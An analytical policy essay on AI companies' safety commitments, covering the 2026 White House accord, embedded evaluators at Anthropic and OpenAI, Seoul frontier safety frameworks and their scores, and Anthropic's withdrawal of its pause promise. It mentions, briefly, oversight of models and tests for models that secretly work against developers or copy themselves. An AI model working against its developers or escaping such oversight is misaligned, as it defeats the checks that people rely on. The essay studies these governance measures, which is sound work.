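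The accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits", under which each company promised to:

- run robust internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
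- empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". However, the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn its four steps into law as the technology develops.

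They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The four layers omit much of what the companies accepted in 2023, including protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, watermarking and public reporting. Their scope is broader, however, because they apply to a company's models during training, however powerful those models are. They therefore avoid the main gap in both versions of the 2023 scope clause.

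Wang and colleagues had ended their study with three recommendations for future commitments. A commitment should be precise, with a specific goal and a statement of the evidence that would show a company had met it. It should target particular companies or a particular role in the AI supply chain. It should also be publicly verifiable, for instance through a report six months later on what each company had done.

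The accord is precise about structure, since a board committee and an outside auditor either exist or don't, but it is vague about substance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories agreed on neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The phrase "operating as intended" is a larger problem because the company decides what it intends its controls to do. An auditor could approve a weak control that worked as designed, a defect that Responsible Care's certification also had.

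The accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments. Its signatories are a smaller and more similar group, and its text covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. However, Crowell & Moring note that far more companies deploy such models than train them, and it is still uncertain whether the deployers will adopt the accord.

Verification is the weakest point. The auditor and the internal team report to the board committee, and none of the four promises requires anyone to publish the findings. What the public learns therefore depends on the terms each company agrees with its evaluators.

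### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in a statement that also noted that it had signed the accord. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most capable AI models, now has "employee-like access" to the company's systems. METR will publish its findings on the risks.

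The team has six members. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

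Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information. METR has also promised to describe the limits of its access in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

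Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, the only organisation in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier access system. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. CNA cites a person familiar with the talks who thought Anthropic had recently become more open.

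Anthropic chose its own evaluator, which is an obvious weakness. It says evaluators must hold no equity in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's record is more reassuring than these conditions. In May 2026, before it had employee-like access, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development, and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also judged that a survey on the use of the model gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

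The accord probably did not cause this arrangement. By 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing, Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that day to match the pledge.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and the research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They are to examine the alignment of models and the safeguards around them. Depending on the assessment, they receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems. OpenAI presented this work as support for its commitments under the accord, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

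The most detailed terms concern Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

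Critics think the access falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage employees who have something awkward to report.

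Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. These points are fair for a first attempt. None of the critics' complaints amounts to a breach of the accord, which sets no minimum level of access for evaluators and has no rule about who may speak to whom.

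The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge of employee-like access. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not the pledge. This resembles the shopping among principles that Floridi warned about, except that OpenAI had made both promises itself. The accord's clause on auditors is so loose that both METR's desks at Anthropic and the pre-approved conversations at OpenAI can count as keeping it.

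## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks companies wrote to meet them

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how a developer will identify and limit severe risks from its most capable models. They were to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later, and twelve of the twenty have published a framework. The White House had asked every company to accept the same eight commitments, but after Seoul each company wrote its own text. It could therefore leave out a burdensome clause when drafting, instead of accepting the clause and then neglecting it.

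### What the companies promised

The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first five, each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of its models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it chose them;
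- describe how it will keep risks below those thresholds, including how it will secure unreleased model weights;
- decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if nothing can keep its risks below the thresholds;
- keep investing in its ability to do all this.

The other three paragraphs cover internal accountability, public transparency and outsiders' role in assessing risks. The companies also affirmed, in a single sentence, a list of good practices that matches the eight White House commitments almost item for item.

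Each company chooses its own thresholds, but outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has crossed them. A company may change its approach as the science develops if it publishes its reasons. The commitments make no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful.

The scope clause has a gap like the one in the White House commitments. It covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a developer that trails the leaders can argue that none of its models qualifies. The promise to publish a framework is easier to check because it had a deadline.

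At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four developers had made a similar promise to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access.

### Who published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, and Magic and Naver published theirs later in 2024. Most of the others published just before the deadline of 10 February 2025. Meta did so on 3 February and Microsoft on 8 February, according to the copy of METR's index in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. The UK government was still adding signatories that week, according to the update log of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

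| Signatories | What they published |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | A framework by the deadline |
| xAI | A draft by the deadline, and a final text in August 2025 |
| NVIDIA | A framework shortly after the deadline |
| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance practices |
| Samsung | A framework for AI that runs on devices |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | No framework |

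Companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This timing suggests that the deadline pushed some of them to write theirs.

Estimates of how many companies broke the promise depend on the standard used. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight, the total if IBM and Samsung count as failures, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, found that ten of the original sixteen had fallen short. It required companies to meet every part of the promise, so Meta and xAI failed even though they had published something. It gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

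At least two of the six still have no public framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence gathered until June 2026, urges Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish one. According to the index, Z.ai relies on Chinese regulation and defers to government guidance on the most extreme risks. That may be reasonable under a strict regulator, but Z.ai was already subject to Chinese law when it committed to publishing a framework.

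### The parts of a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine elements and records which of the twelve frameworks contain each.

| Element | What the company undertakes | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that would make a model severely risky | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Model weight security | Protect the weights from theft | Naver |
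| Deployment mitigations | Limit access or behaviour to prevent misuse | None |
| Halting deployment | Hold back a model if safeguards are not ready | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Halting development | Stop building a model if safeguards are not ready | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation | Test hard enough not to underestimate a model | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Evaluation frequency | Say when and how often to test | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
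| Accountability | Set up internal or external oversight | None |
| Updates | Say how the policy will change | None |

The frameworks of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have all nine elements, while Cohere's has only four. The three elements that appear in every framework are relatively easy to promise. Most developers want some protection against misuse anyway, a company can satisfy METR's accountability element by stating an intention, and an update clause leaves the company free to revise everything else. The most common omissions are thorough testing and a duty to stop development, both of which could delay a product.

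Some of these omissions contradict what the companies signed. The Seoul text calls for thresholds and for a commitment not to "develop or deploy" a model that is too risky. Cohere's framework has no thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment.

Companies also chose which dangers to cover. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Google DeepMind covers these and harmful manipulation. G42 covers only cyberattacks and biological threats, and Meta covers only those and chemical threats. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a minority of frameworks address other risks, such as large-scale discrimination and child sexual exploitation.

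Cohere is the clearest case of a company that covered the risks of particular uses instead of catastrophic risks. Its framework lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere explicitly left out radiological and nuclear risks and models that copy themselves, arguing that studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

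Cohere does well on the disclosure question, one of the four for telling tailoring from cherry-picking, because it names the risks it omitted and gives a reason. The risks it chose are also serious, and its customers are more likely to encounter them than the omitted ones. But every other signatory could give the same reason, because the evidence on self-copying models is equally immature for all of them. A company can also cover both kinds of risk, as NVIDIA did by including large-scale discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

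### How the frameworks scored

METR's table records whether an element is present but not how strong it is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure strength in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and took their standard from earlier work that adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance to AI.

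They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (reducing them with safeguards), and governance. Each area counted equally, but the criteria within it had different weights. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned, 25% if it covered it partially, 50% if moderately, and 100% if in an exemplary way. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

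Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to treat G42's third place with some caution.

The six companies whose frameworks have all nine of METR's elements scored from 18% to 34%, so the presence of an element is weak evidence of what it contains. METR counts xAI among the companies that address the security of model weights, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI zero for its security measures because it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon gave nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses, and scored 74% on the same point.

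### The peer ceiling

A median of 18% doesn't by itself show that companies are picking the convenient parts, because AI risk management is young and nobody may know how to meet some of the criteria. Stelling and colleagues estimated how much was already achievable by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies had earned on each criterion and combining these scores with the usual weights. A company that copied the best clause on every point would score 54%, which they call the peer ceiling.

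This company would have a risk committee of managers and yearly external audits, as G42 does, a board that can reverse decisions, as OpenAI does, and an executive responsible for the policy, as Anthropic does. Each of these clauses already existed in a public document, so the 36 points between the median and the ceiling consist of commitments that at least one company had already made. The 46 points above the ceiling are better evidence of immaturity, since no company had earned them.

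| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the main problem in governance is getting companies to adopt existing practices, while in risk analysis new methods still need to be developed. Banking and nuclear power have long used audit functions and risk officers, which AI companies can copy. But there is no established method for setting an acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe, or for showing that a safeguard keeps the risk below it.

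The ceiling probably overstates what a real company could do. It takes the best of twelve scores on each criterion, so it tends to include scores that the researchers set too generously. Of the 65 best scores, 16 came from companies outside the five with the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company can easily promise strict controls if it never expects to build a model that triggers them. A clause that works in one company may also fail in another.

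These objections lower the 54% but don't close the gap. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance and Meta 15%, and both have the money and staff for an audit committee. They may have stronger internal arrangements than they describe. But one purpose of a published framework is to let outsiders hold the company to it, and outsiders can't do that with arrangements they don't know about.

### Discretion, unknown risks and oversight

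The wording is loosest for the most burdensome commitments. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions to pause, and leave the final decision to executives. OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. Four companies earned the highest score for a policy of halting development, which was 50%. One of them, xAI, promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

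Several companies also measure their own risk against that of competitors. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's model below the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 text allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same capability without them. The Frontier Model Forum defends such flexibility because fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That is a real problem, but if every company compares itself with the others, they can all lower their standards together, which no clause in the Seoul text permits.

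Almost none of the twelve companies committed to looking for risks their frameworks didn't already list. Nine scored zero on this and the other three scored 10%. Immaturity can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, which OpenAI later removed.

Independent oversight is also rare. Eight companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Responsible Care's certification had a similar limit. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic has since agreed to much of this in its terms with METR, so such a promise was possible.

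Revisions weakened some frameworks further. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers but also made several commitments vaguer. It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and dropped a numerical benchmark for how much a model would have to speed up AI research. Companies should explain such changes under the Seoul commitments, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these. Anthropic did publish extensive reasons in 2026 when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

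### Does a nuclear standard suit AI?

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed companies' documents rather than their conduct. They also checked whether a framework describes a process without assessing its quality, so a company could earn points for a threshold set too high to catch anything. The scores also involve judgment, although the researchers published their reasoning for each one.

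Other assessments rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework is worded more firmly, which may have little to do with how safely the company builds models.

A more basic objection to the standard is that AI developers have no track record from which to estimate the probability that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. Airlines and nuclear operators learned from decades of accidents and equipment failures, so they can estimate how often a part will break and how much a backup helps. If AI developers had to state a probability anyway, they might invent a figure to satisfy the auditors.

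Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also argue that waiting for accidents to provide data would be dangerous, because some AI harms could be irreversible. That is a reason for precaution, but the data are still missing, so the objection is strong for risk analysis, where even the peer ceiling was only 39%. It is much weaker against the governance scores, because a company can appoint a risk officer or let its auditors see the evidence without accident statistics.

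### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It described the release as experimental and said documentation would follow when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a model card, a short document that summarises a model's abilities and test results. Critics thought the card contained too little about the safety tests.

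In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

Google addressed whether anyone had tested the model, but the complaint was also about what the public could learn and when. The Seoul text requires "public transparency" about how a company carries out its commitments and an explanation of how outsiders take part. It sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model and lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information, so the delay alone is hard to call a clear breach.

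It is easier to criticise on substance. People were using the model during those weeks, and they faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. If a company can postpone its report by calling a product experimental, the report may arrive too late to influence anyone's decision to use the product.

Stelling and colleagues found that the September 2025 version of Google's framework contained no commitment to publish evaluation results. Google only aimed to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety. The company could therefore publish its next report just as late without breaking its own policy.

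### xAI's draft and final framework

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025. It expected the draft to apply only to future models that it was not yet developing, and planned to release an updated version within three months. That date passed in May without one. In July xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had undertaken to share evaluation results. The final framework appeared in August.

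Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's February draft with the final text from August. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the final text, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency with "we may notify". xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 had exceeded the thresholds for cyber capabilities a month before the final text appeared.

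xAI could reply that a draft exists to be changed and that this one never covered Grok 4. Both points are correct, but they mean that a company that had promised a framework by February released a new flagship model in July with no policy in force for it. The timing also makes the deletion look convenient. xAI may have had a technical reason to drop the thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the revisions they compared.

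xAI's final text has some strengths. It contains the most detailed published account of how someone might use AI to build a biological weapon, and it protects employees who report violations. xAI scored 22% for identifying risks, which is above the median, but it committed to very little that would reduce them and scored 5% for treating them, the lowest of the twelve companies.

xAI nevertheless claimed to have substantially implemented the framework, in a survey answer recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute could find no procedure at xAI that linked a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, and it judged the thresholds effectively non-binding. Both assessments could be accurate, since a framework that commits a company to so little is easy to implement.

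## Anthropic's scaling policy and the weakening of promises to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was much more demanding than xAI's. It included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deploying a model if stated safeguards were not in place. Anthropic made this promise in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer who stops alone lets careless ones take the lead.

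### The 2023 design

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level paired a capability threshold with the safeguards a model at that level would need.

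Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but wouldn't help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it scored 50% on a set of tasks that tested whether it might copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to protect the weights so well that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal them and even a government would find it expensive. Anthropic could release the model only after leading experts had tried to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed.

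A promise to pause works only if the developer notices the danger in time. Anthropic therefore committed to testing for the next level every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power, had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. A model that passed one round should therefore not have been able to reach that level before the next.

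If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the alarm was false, the company could write better tests, but it would have to revise its policy before resuming training. If the danger was real, training would stay stopped until the containment safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

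Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it rejected the idea that rivals' dangerous language models could make its own acceptable, since that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom". But it said that in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, it might loosen its rules substantially after consulting governments.

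Anthropic promoted its commitment to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the approach the British government was advocating, the company called the commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its scaling policy.

### Smaller revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic first loosened the testing rules. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, which it thought the science of testing could not yet support. It also admitted that it had not fully followed the first version of the policy. According to Anthropic's (2026) revision log, one round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders could hardly have found them without Anthropic's help, so it deserves credit for admitting them.

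Anthropic changed its policy twice in 2025, shortly before the policy's first serious test. The 2023 text required Anthropic to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped that requirement in March 2025 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May, with ASL-4 still largely undefined. Also in May, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. It reasoned that a biological attack was more likely to come from many users bypassing a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. This change may have been legitimate tailoring, since the reasoning fits the purpose of the clause, but it also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic had to meet it.

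Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a promise to pause. If Anthropic lacked the required safeguards, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, and would not train an equally capable model until its security was good enough.

However, a footnote in this version reversed the 2023 footnote. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

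### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The table compares it with the 2023 text. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

| Subject | 2023 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
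| Capability thresholds | Levels with tests that trigger a response | Four broad thresholds, mostly without fixed tests |
| Required safeguards | A list of controls for each level | Plans for the company, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| Rivals' dangerous models | No excuse for Anthropic's own | Can help justify going ahead, if Anthropic explains why |
| Finances | Plan for a pause | No equivalent |
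| Public reporting | Test results "where possible" | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |
| Outside review | Not required | A yearly check of procedures, and a review of some Risk Reports |
| Internal oversight | A responsible scaling officer, and anonymous reporting by staff | Both kept |
| Changes to the policy | The board approves them after consulting the trust | The same |

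Anthropic still promised to delay a model in two situations. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay the model until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such a case, it will delay its own model until its safety measures are as good as theirs.

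Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but did not meet that definition would not trigger either promise. For such models, Anthropic promised to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 measures, whatever competitors did.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. That is the situation Anthropic was worried about, and the one in which a promise to pause would matter most. In such a race, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide what to do. If they rely heavily on a comparison with rivals, the board and the trust must also approve their decision.

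The new reporting duties are an improvement. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and say when a model poses a significant risk even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. METR was able to challenge the reasoning in the February report because Anthropic had put it in writing. But Anthropic must get a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. No model counted as highly capable in February.

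The roadmap is weaker. Anthropic calls its contents public goals and "not hard commitments", though it intends not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met one goal in October, almost three months early. It built an automated system to find ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons, and compared the system with the outsiders it pays to find such flaws. This work is useful, but Anthropic set the goal and graded the result, and missing the goal would not have delayed a release.

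Anthropic also removed a sentence from the 2025 version saying that the policy helped it meet its White House and Seoul commitments. In Seoul, it had promised to hold back a model that is too risky, with no exception for cases where rivals are careless, and version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that promise. Anthropic could reply that it published its reasons for the change, as the Seoul text requires.

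### The argument against pausing alone

In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth, and a company might be unable to achieve the strictest security without a government's help.

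Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Loose definitions would also have been much harder for outsiders to detect, so the open withdrawal was the more honest choice.

The main argument for the change is about competition. If one developer pauses while others continue with poor safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the rest of the industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME*, in an interview that Futurism quotes, that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". The argument needs at least four premises:

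- If Anthropic stopped, its rivals would carry on with weaker safeguards.
- Anthropic's work at the frontier reduces the total risk by more than its own models add to it.
- A pause would cost the company most of that benefit.
- Anthropic can judge all this fairly in its own case.

There is good evidence for the first, given how little most developers promised after Seoul. But the announcement contains some evidence against it. Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If rivals followed Anthropic when it made the promise, some may also follow now that it has withdrawn that promise.

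The second premise is very hard to test. A second dangerous model adds less risk than the first, but it still gives an attacker another set of safeguards to try. Anthropic's presence may also push rivals to develop models faster. The benefits Anthropic claims, such as better research and more influence on policy, are real, but nobody has measured them against these risks.

Anthropic could lose its influence if a pause put it two years behind, but probably not if the delay were only two months. In 2023 the company planned to spend any pause building the missing safeguards while its partners kept using its existing models.

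The fourth premise is the weakest, because Anthropic earns money from the models it decides to release. The trust and the board mostly see evidence that Anthropic's staff prepare for them.

Even if all four premises hold, they don't justify everything that Anthropic removed. It conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and the 2025 footnote already let it lower its safeguards if a reckless rival got ahead. Under the 2025 text, Anthropic had to pause unless it could point to a rival that was endangering the world. Version 3.0 lets it continue unless it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. Companies rarely know that much about one another, so when Anthropic is uncertain, the default is now to continue.

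Any other developer could use the same argument. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. A reason that would excuse anybody is usually a sign of cherry-picking, and the clause Anthropic dropped was potentially its most expensive. But this reason applies to every developer because they all face the same problem. Each may sincerely prefer that everyone stop and still refuse to stop first. If so, the remedy is a rule that covers all of them, and Anthropic does recommend that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

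### Whether Anthropic could have foreseen the problem

Anthropic had anticipated competition. In 2023, it considered the excuse of rivals' dangerous models and rejected it. In its 2026 announcement, it said it had also expected that some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It had hoped, too optimistically, that governments would see the danger by then and help to coordinate.

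Outsiders Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht also predicted, in July 2024, that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher's summary in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, they reasoned that training runs cost billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for them will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company that starts out caring about safety must then, on their account, behave like any other business to stay at the frontier. Gallagher draws on the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of these companies, but the prediction came 19 months before Anthropic's rewrite.

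Hermle and Leicht were right about the outcome. Their explanation is harder to confirm, since Anthropic blamed its rivals and the political climate and did not mention its investors.

Futurism also points to possible pressure from the US government. On the day of the announcement, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly told Anthropic to relax its limits on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. But that dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the scaling policy did not cover, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the dispute and the policy change were connected.

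### What a revisable promise is worth

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily think the company was making commitments it could not go back on.

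The 2023 text supports only part of this defence. It let the board change the policy, but the only case it described for loosening the policy because of others' actions was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. Ordinary commercial rivals with weaker safeguards don't fit that description. The warning Karnofsky described matches the 2025 footnote much better than the 2023 text. Careful readers also took the pause to be a commitment, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes it as one.

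Karnofsky's better argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty about what Anthropic's systems could do. Gallagher quotes him as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a positive test would stop the company's main business, the people who run the test have a strong reason to find a negative result. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

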